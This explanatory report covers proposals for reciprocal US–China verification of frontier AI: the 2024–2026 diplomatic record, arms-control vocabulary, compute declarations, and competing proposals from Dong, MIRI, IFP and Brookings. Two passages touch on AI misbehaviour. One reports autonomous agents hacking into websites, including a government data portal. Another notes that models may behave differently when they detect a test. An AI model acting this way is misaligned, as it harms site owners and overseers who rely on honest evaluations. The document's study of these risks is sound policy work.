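# Reciprocal verification of frontier AI acceptable to both the United States and China

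## What the two governments have agreed, and what verification would add

Under reciprocal verification of frontier AI, the United States and China would each give the other evidence that it is keeping a shared rule about its most powerful AI, and each would accept the checks it asks of the other. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the systems that companies and governments build on them. No such arrangement exists. As of early December 2026, the two governments have a dialogue on AI risks, a promised channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, an unwritten understanding about military AI, and an announcement of "joint guardrails" that so far has no content. None of these entitles either side to check what the other does.

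### The record from 2024 to 2026

American and Chinese officials first held government talks on AI risk in Geneva in May 2024, but issued no joint text. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that the decision to use nuclear weapons must stay in human hands, according to the Czech news report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* from Centrum.cz. The pledge included no means of verification.

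When Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the two countries agreed to launch a new round of AI safety talks, as Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. The summit's broader result was the phrase "constructive relationship of strategic stability", which appears in the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two governments' accounts of the summit and concluded that they did not mean the same thing by stability. The governments can conduct diplomacy despite that difference, but they would need to agree on what a rule means before anyone could check compliance with it.

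Trump received Xi in Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House then announced a bilateral channel for incidents and a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" intended "to exchange views on risks and benefits". SI is Trump's preferred name for AI. China's State Council published almost the same sentences with "AI" in place of "SI" (both texts are in ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis* that the leaders ended their talks without a formal AI agreement.

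The incident channel is the most concrete item on the list, and it shows most clearly what verification would add. OpenAI has acknowledged that its autonomous agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. In the Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche says that if agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure in the same way, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. A hotline can deliver a denial within minutes, but the government receiving it still has to decide whether to believe it. Verification would provide grounds to believe or reject the denial. The channel also has more basic gaps. In the same article, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether the text defines an "incident" and who sits at each end.

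On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). Sharing testing methods is a much smaller step than either government testing the other's models.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called on both countries to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that both sides agree "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA, the US-funded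 broadcaster, reported that no written statement released after the talks contained this understanding. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

It is hard to see how anyone could check the agreement as it stands. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation or a person would have to confirm each strike. An inspector would need to know which standard applies before checking anything. Even then, a human approval inside a command system probably leaves little evidence that a foreign government could see.

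Also on 20 November, Trump told reporters that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". He did not describe them, and KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no further detail on when the two sides would negotiate them or how the guardrails would apply.

A fourth meeting this year should take place at the G20 summit in Miami in December, which was still days away when The Korea Times published *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) on 3 December. The article lists the subjects of the joint statement that Trump and Xi issued with Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen as United Nations reform, nuclear risk, energy supplies and the jurisdiction of international courts, but not AI. It also cites reports that a memorandum on preventing military accidents is progressing slowly amid differing views inside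 the US administration. That memorandum concerns ships and aircraft, where the two militaries already have working groups, so its pace is a useful guide to how long a first written text on AI might take.

### What each government says about binding rules

Trump told the other Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, hours before he met Xi, that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control and stifle SI". Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* reports both this statement and his softer remark that "we have to watch it". Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) records that, before the September summit, he had written that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same. The promise of joint guardrails came a day after the Shenzhen speech. These statements would be consistent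 if Trump rejects worldwide rules but would consider a deal between the two countries alone, though he has not said so.

Xi speaks more favorably of rules. According to Daily Sabah, he said in the summer of 2026 that AI should be "always under human control" and called for more "laws and regulations, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems". A state can set up all of these domestically, under its own officials. Xi did not mention a treaty with the United States or foreigners checking Chinese companies, so his remarks don't show that he would accept inspection.

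Meanwhile, the rivalry over chips has intensified. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese entities rent computing power. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. In Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), Cui Fan, a trade economist in Beijing, sees the American approach as an attempt to manage risks jointly with China while keeping a technological advantage. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times, thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him freer to talk, but still considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chan's judgement concerns a comprehensive deal, and neither president has publicly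 accepted or refused a narrow agreement with modest checks.

### The vocabulary of checking

Most of these terms come from arms control. A *declaration* is a state's formal statement of what it holds or does, such as the AI chips on its territory or the large training runs its companies plan. *Monitoring* is gathering evidence, including evidence on whether a declaration is true. *Verification* is judging from that evidence whether the other party is keeping the agreement.

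The difference matters because better instruments do not settle the judgement. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) illustrates this with the talks on a nuclear test ban in early 1963. Seismology could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so a complete ban would have required visits to suspicious sites. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and Washington asked for seven. This gap was one of the obstacles to a complete ban. The talks failed, and the treaty that the governments signed later that year did not cover underground tests. In Daley's account, the two figures reflected how much remaining doubt each government was prepared to accept, and neither came from a technical expert.

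A state can monitor another without permission through *national technical means*, which are its own methods of watching from outside, such as satellites and signals intelligence. An *on-site inspection*, in which foreign or international inspectors visit a facility, requires permission. A *routine* inspection follows a schedule under standing rules, while a *challenge* inspection is one the other side demands on suspicion. The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for both. The *host state* is the one whose sites the inspectors examine, and the *inspecting state* is the one that examines them or relies on the result.

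Inspected buildings usually contain secrets unrelated to the agreement. The usual way to protect them is *managed access*, a set of rules that lets the host cover equipment, remove papers or close off rooms, as long as the inspectors can still check what they came to check.

### A reference agreement

A simple agreement makes it possible to ask what each of these tools would have to achieve. It has two clauses:

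- Each side declares in advance every training run above a set amount of compute.
- Neither side may carry out a run above that amount without declaring it.

Daley considers almost the same case, and adds that someone must monitor each declared run. The agreement sets no caps, so a government that declares its runs may train as large a model as it likes. In return for its declarations, it gets warning of what the other side is about to build.

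*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model. A common rule of thumb puts it at six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (the word fragments in the training data). Take a model with one trillion parameters that trains on 20 trillion tokens:

6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP

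If one advanced chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, or about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ a day, the run takes roughly 3.5 million chip-days, which is 35,000 chips for 100 days. These figures are illustrative, but they show why people who design agreements are interested in compute. A run of that size needs a large building and a lot of power, and it lasts months, so there is time to notice it before the model is finished.

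In Daley's sketch, national law would require AI laboratories, cloud providers and the operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A jointly controlled technical secretariat would compare reports of chip use with chip inventories, and would request managed access if the evidence suggested a breach. The two governments would agree in advance on what counts as a serious violation and what the consequences would be.

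Daley acknowledges that all of this assumes both governments gain more from warning than from concealment. If a large enough lead in frontier AI proved lasting and decisive, the leader would have little reason to join, and no inspection procedure could change that.

For the reference agreement to work, each side needs answers to four questions about the other.

1. **Where are the chips?** The number of chips, multiplied by their speed and the time available, sets a ceiling on the compute a country can spend. Without a reasonable count, the inspecting state cannot tell whether the declared runs account for most of the other side's capacity or a small part of it.
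2. **What are the chips running?** The same cluster may train a new model one month and serve paying customers or a defence ministry the next. The inspecting state has to learn whether a workload is a training run and how large it is, ideally without learning much else.
3. **What can the models do?** Compute is a stand-in for capability, and an imperfect one. More efficient training methods get more out of the same number of operations, and Daley notes that models can also gain abilities by computing for longer when they answer, with no new training run. Tests of finished models would show whether the threshold still catches the systems that worry both governments.
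4. **Is anything hidden?** A declaration covers only what its author chose to include. An undeclared data centre would escape the first three checks, and a run that a government splits among several companies or countries might look like a set of small, permitted ones.

The last question is the hardest because evidence from declared sites cannot show that there are no undeclared ones. In practice a government would settle for enough confidence that it would discover a large violation in time to respond.

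### Why each founder has to accept the checks it asks for

Some proposals would place this work in an international AI agency with the United States and China as founding members. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is the obvious precedent, but its inspection rules would not suit such an agency. The treaty requires states without nuclear weapons to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, while the five recognised nuclear powers admit its inspectors only by voluntary arrangement. The powerful states could build that system without submitting fully to it because its main purpose was to monitor other states. The reference agreement concerns the largest training runs in the world, and Trump himself describes the two countries as the only leading players in the field, so an AI agency that exempted its founders would have almost nothing to inspect.

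Neither country can impose an arrangement on the other, since either could refuse to join or withdraw later. Each must therefore accept the same obligations it demands of the other. If American negotiators ask for inspectors to enter a Chinese data centre at two days' notice, they must expect Chinese inspectors at an American one, quite possibly in a building where a private company keeps its most valuable models and also works for the Pentagon. If Chinese negotiators ask to test unreleased American models, Chinese companies will have to hand over theirs.

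Such an agency can therefore use only the checks that both states would agree to host, even if each would like to carry out more on the other. Those checks must also produce evidence strong enough to satisfy two governments with different fears and different domestic critics. These requirements are hard to meet together. Measures that reveal very little are easy to host but may not reassure anyone, while a search thorough enough to settle most doubts may be more than either side would allow in its own laboratories.

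Bessent's formula for the whole relationship was "balance and reciprocity", which the two countries could achieve with different measures of similar weight, since their AI industries differ. For example, one could provide fuller records while the other accepted more visits. Each government would still have to give access to something it would rather keep closed, and defend that at home to people who had no part in the agreement.

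## The case for verification that does not depend on trust

A common objection to any such agreement is that the two governments do not trust each other. David Sacks, who advises Donald Trump on AI, told Fox News in September 2026 that "we don't have trust and we can't verify", according to the Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). George Chen, a partner at the advisory firm The Asia Group, was more hopeful about the official talks, but said in The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that "the substance will come only after mutual trust is built".

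Several Chinese and Western researchers accept that trust is missing but think the checks should come first. They argue that rivals who can catch each other cheating can agree to things that neither would accept on the other's word. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, bases the argument on self-interest, saying that restraint is rational for a government only if it has "sufficient confidence that the other is also constrained". US Vice President JD Vance described the same problem when asked about pausing dangerous AI development. He said he did not know, because China might carry on while the United States paused. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a technical paper on monitoring data centres, quotes his answer in its introduction.

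### Why a check can do the work of trust

Without checks, a government can safely agree only to rules that would do it little harm if the other side broke them. The 2024 pledge to maintain human control over nuclear decisions is probably one such rule, since each government has its own reasons to keep a person in charge. A limit on AI training is different because a country that complies may fall behind if the other does not.

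A simplified calculation shows what checks change. Suppose a government gains G if it cheats and gets away with it, loses L if the other side finds out, and faces a probability p of discovery. Cheating is a bad bet when pL is greater than (1 − p)G, which means when

p > G / (G + L)

If a state would gain as much from successful cheating as it would lose from being caught, a chance of discovery above 50 per cent is enough to deter it. If it would gain nine times as much as it would lose, the chance has to exceed 90 per cent. The checks can therefore be imperfect, but they have to improve as the gain from cheating grows. If cheating could bring a lasting and decisive lead, the case that worried Daley, hardly any check would be good enough.

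The result also depends on L, which inspectors do not control. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, stops at the discovery of a violation and does not specify the response. The simplest penalty is for the other country to stop keeping the rule as well. That requires no court, but it deters violations only if the other country can still catch up.

Sacks also claimed that verification is impossible. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* disputed this in July 2025. Using deliberately pessimistic assumptions, the report found that states could verify many agreements without speculative advances in technology. It estimated that rules on AI in data centres could become verifiable within a few years, given serious effort. Some agreements could rely on existing hardware, while others would first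 need heavy investment in monitoring equipment. Sacks's claim is therefore more reasonable if it is limited to what governments could check today.

### Dong Ting's reversal of the usual order

The clearest Chinese version of the argument comes from Dong Ting, an associate professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Her main example in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026) is Mythos, the model that Anthropic released to selected institutions in April 2026 before opening it more widely. She writes that whoever classified Mythos as potentially catastrophic relied mainly on standards that American institutions had written for American products. Outsiders could not easily tell whether the developer had assessed the model alone or with others. Access then followed geopolitical camps more closely than safety records.

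Dong calls the cyber, biological and chemical risks genuine, but she objects that the same vocabulary also shields American firms and gives export controls "a respectable name", so a foreign government cannot easily tell the two uses apart. Beijing therefore sees an evaluation system built on the closed models of US companies as inseparable from those companies' interests. Washington gets little reassurance from an open safety pledge that outsiders cannot verify, however sincere it is, and each government's position hardens the other's.

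Dong argues that cooperation should come before trust. She says the logic of the usual advice, to rebuild trust first, "is sound, but the order is wrong." She cites Cold War arms control as a precedent, which used seismic monitoring, satellite images and on-site inspections so that neither side had to rely on the other's intentions.

Her diagnosis supports this. If each government discounts evidence because the other side produced it, friendlier relations will not improve the evidence much, but a test that both can repeat might. She wants third parties to run replicable tests before release to check whether a model can write attack code, spread dangerous knowledge, deceive and manipulate. After release, tamper-evident records would show which model ran, what tools it used and what it did. Scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere would decide together which capabilities to test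 and what evidence a developer must produce before deployment.

She acknowledges that governments will still argue over where to place red lines and where the test data came from. She concludes that verification has to be continuous and as adversarial as arms control was, because models are opaque, change quickly and may behave differently when they detect a test.

Dong does not propose a cap on training or ask China to admit American inspectors, though she cites on-site inspections as a precedent. She does not speak for the government, but her essay is evidence that a scholar at a leading Chinese university can publicly call for external checks, and that Americans are not alone in demanding proof.

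### From policy goals to checkable claims

On 24 November 2026 the Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit that organises dialogues between Chinese and Western scientists, published a joint paper that approaches the problem more practically. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, ask what the two countries could verify together and what they could not. The twelve authors include Lu Chuanying, Wang Dong, Jeffrey Ding and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. Two others, Saad Siddiqui and Sören Mindermann, had also worked on Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*

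Their starting point is that governments have to turn policy goals into concrete claims before anyone can check them. An inspector can do nothing with "keep AI under human control". Amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, gives three examples of claims that are specific enough:

- A given set of chips is only running finished models (*inference*) and is not training new ones.
- The model running on those chips is a particular one that has passed certain tests.
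- A training run is following the code and data that the parties agreed.

The reference agreement, for example, requires large training runs to be declared. For a data centre with no declared run, this duty becomes a claim of the inference kind, that the chips there did no large-scale training in a given month, such as March. That claim is either true or false, and both governments can discuss what evidence would settle it.

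What engineers should build also depends on which claims need checking. Amodo notes that some tools can check several rules and others only one, and it asks governments and companies to say which claims matter most. Amodo is a hardware company building a pilot system of this kind, so it has an interest in concluding that verification is feasible. Its general confidence is less persuasive than its description of a testbed run by another firm, Lucid Computing, in which a government-funded team of attackers controls the test plan and publishes the results, including the failures.

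Shih and colleagues sort methods of verifying a claim into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. The labels suggest that confidence comes from people and institutions such as auditors in the first category, from evidence that the other side can confirm mathematically in the second, and from equipment in and around the data centre in the third. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, describes a technique that fits the proof-based category, in which one party runs agreed code on private data and the other confirms the result without seeing the data.

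The paper calls the three approaches complementary, which seems right because a proof cannot reveal an undeclared building, and an auditor who finds one may not be able to tell what its chips have computed.

Shih and colleagues say that the mechanisms differ in maturity, and that finding practical arrangements acceptable to both sides will take more research, testing and discussion with public authorities and industry. They offer their work as preparation for more capable systems, which may call for more ambitious measures.

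### A near-total halt, with inspectors in the building

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a far more demanding plan. Researchers at this American nonprofit believe that superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than humans at every cognitive task, could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt, possibly for decades.

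The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs approval and monitoring, and anything smaller is unrestricted. Further training of models that existed before the agreement has a lower ceiling of 10²³ FLOP. The ban would have covered DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in 2025, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The illustrative run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP under the reference agreement is 120 times the limit.

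To enforce the limits, each country would have to put every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a declared facility. It would have 120 days from the treaty's entry into force to register those chips, and would then have to update the register at least every 90 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. By the draft's calculations, they would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so an owner below the cluster limit could do small training runs, but a prohibited run would be very slow.

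The United States and China would verify compliance separately, with a shared technical body coordinating the work, so neither would have to rely on a neutral inspectorate. Scher and colleagues think this would give each side the assurance it needs while limiting its autonomy the least, and would not interfere with existing intelligence work. American and Chinese inspectors would both be physically present for each monitored run, and training could start only after both had approved it in writing. Each country could therefore block a medium-sized training run in the other, whether in California or Hangzhou.

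The draft also provides for challenge inspections, modeled on the Chemical Weapons Convention. An Executive Council would approve them, acting only by consensus. Its first members would be the United States and China. Taken alone, the consensus rule would let either country block an inspection on its own territory, where the other would most want one.

Scher and colleagues would also ban research that makes training more efficient, because efficiency gains are a problem for any agreement based on compute. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²² in a little over four years, within reach of a cluster too small to declare. They would check the ban through whistleblowers, intelligence and interviews with researchers.

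Scher and colleagues concede that their plan gives up the American lead, could leak sensitive information and currently has no political support. They suggest working toward it in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects statements that it reads as showing a consistent Chinese willingness to engage, including Xi's call for "a consensus-based global governance framework". Letting a rival's inspectors approve training runs would require much more than a willingness to engage on governance.

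### The employees' letter and a plan to prepare

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They were worried about AI systems doing the research needed to build better ones. Amodo reads the letter as a call for verification, because tools that let countries coordinate on AI are usually called that. The letter is notable because the signatories work at the companies whose data centres inspectors would visit, though they do not speak for their employers.

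The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, found that the letter gave no specific justification for its claims and that "pacing" could mean many different policies. IFP still thought the risks serious enough to prepare for. In its conditional version of pacing, experts would first identify which kinds of automated research are dangerous, and above what threshold. If a company crossed the threshold, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff into safety work or into spreading existing AI more widely. Progress under this policy might still be faster than it is today.

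IFP's recommendations on verification fit that caution. It wants CAISI, the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, to lead a consortium with industry, set up shared hardware for experiments and oversee construction of one fully verifiable data centre. It also wants American intelligence agencies to develop their own ways of monitoring computing abroad. None of these steps needs Chinese consent. IFP also recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to "prepare verification measures".

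### Where the proposals part

These papers all call for the technical work to begin before relations improve, and all assume some information will stay secret. They differ on what the checks are for.

| Proposal | What the parties would check | When | Foreign inspectors on site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong | Models before release, and records of their use afterwards | Start building the tools now | Not proposed |
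| Shih and colleagues | Claims that the two countries have yet to choose | After more research and testing | Left open |
| Scher and colleagues | Training limits, chip locations and restricted research | Chip registers 120 days after entry into force | Required at first |
| IFP | Possible limits on automated AI research | Prepare now, act if a threshold is crossed | Not proposed |

The proposals differ in strictness largely because their estimates of the danger differ. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can predict a model's capabilities before it is trained, so limits must be set well below the level that looks dangerous. IFP considers the evidence too uncertain to justify such low limits, and gives more weight to the medicines and economic growth that a slowdown might delay.

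Scher and colleagues want inspectors on site because today's chips cannot reliably report how they are being used, and they expect secure remote monitoring to take another two to five years to develop. A government that dislikes hosting foreign inspectors therefore has a reason to wait. But in the meantime, more chips spread to more places and training gets cheaper, so there would be more to monitor under an eventual agreement.

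Scher and colleagues would also give China equal power over the treaty, whereas IFP recommends stricter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment to lengthen the American lead, which it regards as a source of time and leverage. A Chinese official who shares Dong's suspicions would see the mixture of motives she describes in a proposal that combines joint safety work with tighter export controls. IFP's domestic research could go ahead without China's cooperation, but the joint preparation could not.

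None of the four fully explains how each country would check that the other's authorities were enforcing the rules at home. *How to Catch a GPU* also leaves this problem out, and warns that legal, commercial and sovereignty disputes may stop an agreement before technical limits do. Scher and colleagues come closest to an answer, proposing that inspectors accompany domestic officials as they move chips into declared sites. They acknowledge that this may not be enough if a government sabotages its own search, and fall back on intelligence gathering and challenge inspections.

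## The case against seeking verified limits

Dong, IFP and the others disagree about how strict a deal should be, but they all think verification is worth preparing for. Some critics would rather the two governments share technical information about AI risks and leave limits alone for now, because they expect negotiating limits to ruin the exchange. Others object to the checks themselves, arguing that an inspection thorough enough to detect cheating would also show a rival more than a government can safely reveal.

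### Exchange without bargaining

In July 2026, the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, published a detailed version of the argument for exchange. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) want specialists from government agencies in both countries to meet regularly and compare how they assess AI models. The specialists would start with technical problems that engineers can discuss: models that help with cyberattacks or with building biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and unreliable models whose defective code or bad advice could cause a disaster in critical infrastructure. Each side would describe its tests and safeguards without requiring anything in return.

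Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants the talks to produce agreements that put some constraints on Chinese AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. MacCarthy and Schonander think he is mistaking the dialogue for an arms control negotiation. They don't want the parties to aim for a treaty or even shared norms, though they accept that red lines might come up after a long period of confidence-building.

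Bargaining could spoil such an exchange. Suppose a Chinese agency has found a good test for whether a model can help design a pathogen. In a technical exchange it has a reason to share the test, because an epidemic that began with an American model could kill people in China too. But if the two governments are negotiating, the agency does better to withhold the test until Washington offers something in return, such as looser chip controls.

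Bargaining also makes each side suspicious of the other's motives. Most Chinese models are open-weight, and MacCarthy and Schonander expect that if the United States used safety talks to press for restrictions on them, China would see an attempt to hold back its industry. They would therefore keep export controls, open-weight policy and Chinese access to American models off the agenda. They also cite the May 2024 Geneva meeting, where the United States sent mainly technical experts, China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into politics and trade. The Geneva example better supports sending delegations with similar expertise than avoiding negotiation.

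Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces the risks of its own AI because its own security requires it, whatever the other does. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan 2026) says that safety work done as a half-hearted concession to a foreign government "simply won't work", because the problem is hard and keeps changing. If Chinese officials only want to trade safety for chips, Sheehan would walk away. He would share techniques selectively. For example, he would probably want even an adversary to adopt a method that makes a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable.

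Sheehan thinks that after enough technical conversation, each side can tell whether its counterparts have thought seriously about a risk, without having to believe the other government's promises. This gives each government some evidence about what the other might do, and makes each less likely to assume that its rival has abandoned safety altogether.

People with experience of these negotiations tend to think a treaty is a long way off. A small poll by Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat, gives some support to Kyle Chan's doubts about a "grand bargain". In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel asked seven former American officials and six participants in unofficial AI dialogues to rate twelve possible topics for government talks. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of meaningful progress: nuclear risk, and using new models to fix flaws in open-source software.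 The unofficial group was more hopeful on nearly everything. Kimmel found most of the respondents through his own contacts, so the poll is best read as the opinion of a few experienced people.

Some Chinese experts have similarly modest expectations. One, quoted in the newsletter AI Safety in China, calls a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic and prefers exchanges on safety evaluation, joint or parallel exercises, and ways to communicate about incidents.

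Officials have so far followed something close to this advice. MacCarthy and Schonander offer the 2024 statement on nuclear decisions as a model because the two governments had to negotiate only the announcement. The understanding on military AI that Bessent described to CNBC after returning from Shenzhen looks much the same. But even exchange needs institutions that neither country has fully built. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the American process for evaluating models is voluntary and incomplete, and Beijing has no agency with clear authority to assess the risks of frontier AI.

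### Why a good inspection can be unacceptable

The objection to the checks themselves rests on a theory from political science. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) examines why rivals seldom agree to limit arms, even though arms races are expensive and an agreement could often produce the same balance of power at lower cost. Fear of cheating can't fully explain this, because a state could always prove its compliance by letting the other side inspect it. The theory therefore also has to explain why more states don't allow inspections.

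Coe and Vaynman model a state that may arm and a rival that monitors it. A deal has to pass two tests. Monitoring must make discovery likely enough to deter cheating, and the inspectors must not learn so much that their government would rather exploit the information than keep the deal. If *D* is the chance of detecting a violation, inspections can support a deal only when

D_min ≤ D_max

*D_min* is the lowest chance of detection that deters the host, and *D_max* is the highest that the host can safely allow. If deterrence requires a 70 per cent chance of detection, but any inspection that achieves more than 60 per cent exposes the host to attack, no deal is possible, even if both governments want one. If a state's own satellites and spies already provide *D_min*, it needs no inspections and *D_max* doesn't matter.

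The lower limit depends on the temptation to cheat. Leaving out the model's discount for future payoffs, a host will comply if

[λ + D(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here *k* is the cost of a secret weapons effort, λ the chance that it succeeds in a given period, and *G* how much better off the host would be with the weapon than if caught. *S* is what the two sides together save by avoiding an arms race or war, so it is the most the rival can offer as a reward for compliance. The host loses that reward if monitoring catches the effort, or if the weapon succeeds and everyone finds out. With invented values of λ = 0.2, *S* = 10 and *k* = 1, detection has to reach about 63 per cent if *G* is 40 and about 88 per cent if *G* is 50.

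The upper limit arises because the inspecting state cannot commit to ignoring what it sees. Coe and Vaynman add what that state could gain by exploiting the information to what the host could gain by shutting inspectors out and arming. If the sum exceeds the total value of keeping the deal, one of the two states will break it.

Without this danger, some deal would always be possible in the model, however tempting it was to cheat, and monitoring would never have to be perfect, so distrust alone doesn't rule out an agreement. Coe and Vaynman's online appendix extends the main results to the case where both sides can arm, which is closer to the position of the United States and China.

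The historical cases fit the theory well. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build in yards that foreign spies could watch. They failed to limit air forces because factories could switch from civilian to military aircraft, and only inspectors could have detected the switch. Britain opposed inspections partly because it did not want other countries to know that its stocks of war material were dangerously low. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of the service that guarded him. Washington was trying to overthrow him at the time, and American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

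Coe and Vaynman chose these cases, along with several Cold War negotiations, so a broader sample might fit their argument less well. But the arms races they chose account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries.

Another important limitation is that the model treats arming as a cost, whereas training a frontier model can produce a profitable product or a useful scientific tool. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge in a footnote that they do not capture deals that sacrifice civilian value to make military limits easier to check. A cap on training would be such a deal. The reference agreement has no cap, so it largely avoids this problem, though its declarations still reveal information.

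### Where AI data centres fall

How much an inspection reveals depends partly on the technology. Daley uses a comparison by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. A ballistic missile silo is large, immobile and looks like little else. A fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and it may sit in a factory full of trade secrets unrelated to weapons.

Vaynman and Volpe distinguish two properties of a technology: how easily an outsider can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely armed forces and industry use it. Enriching uranium for a power station looks much like enriching it for a bomb, but nuclear technology has few uses, so an inspector at an enrichment plant learns little about the rest of the host's army or economy. States could therefore accept close inspection. Widely used technologies whose military and civilian uses are hard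 to tell apart, such as drones and cyber weapons, fall into what Vaynman and Volpe call a dead zone, where rivals have made almost no arms control agreements. The main exception is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no standing system of inspection.

Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall into the dead zone too, because checking what a system is for may require access to its inner workings. They suggest that governments regulate how states use such technologies instead of who possesses them, but governments would then discover a violation only after the harm.

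AI data centres are less hopeless to verify than AI software. A large cluster is conspicuous, so its chips can be located much as a silo can. It is harder to tell what the chips are running because, like a fermenter, the same machines can do civilian and military work. Daley places large clusters uneasily between the two cases. He adds that an inspector checking the size of a training run might also learn how fast a country can mobilise its computing power and where its bottlenecks are. An agreement that covered only chip locations would therefore have a better chance than one that also covered workloads, though the inspecting state would learn less from it.

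### The country that is ahead

Even a cheap and discreet check is unattractive to a government that expects to win. In the illustrative run under the reference agreement, training takes 100 days, so declaring the run before it starts gives the other country at least 100 more days to respond than if it first learned of the model on release. A leading country that believes a short head start will become a lasting advantage will not want to give up those days.

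*AI Dialogue with China*, from the R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, makes an American version of this argument. It advises talking but signing nothing, because other countries could use any limit on American firms to catch up with or overtake them. NIPP (2026), a paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, goes further. It claims that China is interested in AI arms control because it knows it is behind and intends to cheat. If China does intend to cheat, that is a better reason to refuse unverified limits than verified ones.

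The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Xi urged safeguards at the September summit while Trump resisted curbs. This fits the pattern, but Trump objects to AI regulation in general, so the American lead may not be his main reason for resisting curbs.

A country that is behind also has reasons not to seek verified limits. Kimmel observes that China appears to be racing for nuclear parity instead of negotiating limits from a weaker position, and he expects similar behaviour on AI. This is an American's interpretation of China's motives, and it applies best to caps, which could freeze the existing gap. Declarations would raise a different worry, because Chinese laboratories have far less computing power than American ones and a full chip inventory would show exactly how much less. Inspectors would have exposed Britain's empty stores in the 1930s in much the same way.

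The leader's argument depends on an uncertain forecast. Sheehan thinks the American lead in safety techniques is far from guaranteed, given how inventive Chinese researchers have been with fewer chips. Warning is most valuable to a government that thinks it might be surprised. Even McGuire, who wants tighter export controls to keep the American lead as large as possible, says those controls would not rule out cooperation on safety.

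### How much doubt is acceptable

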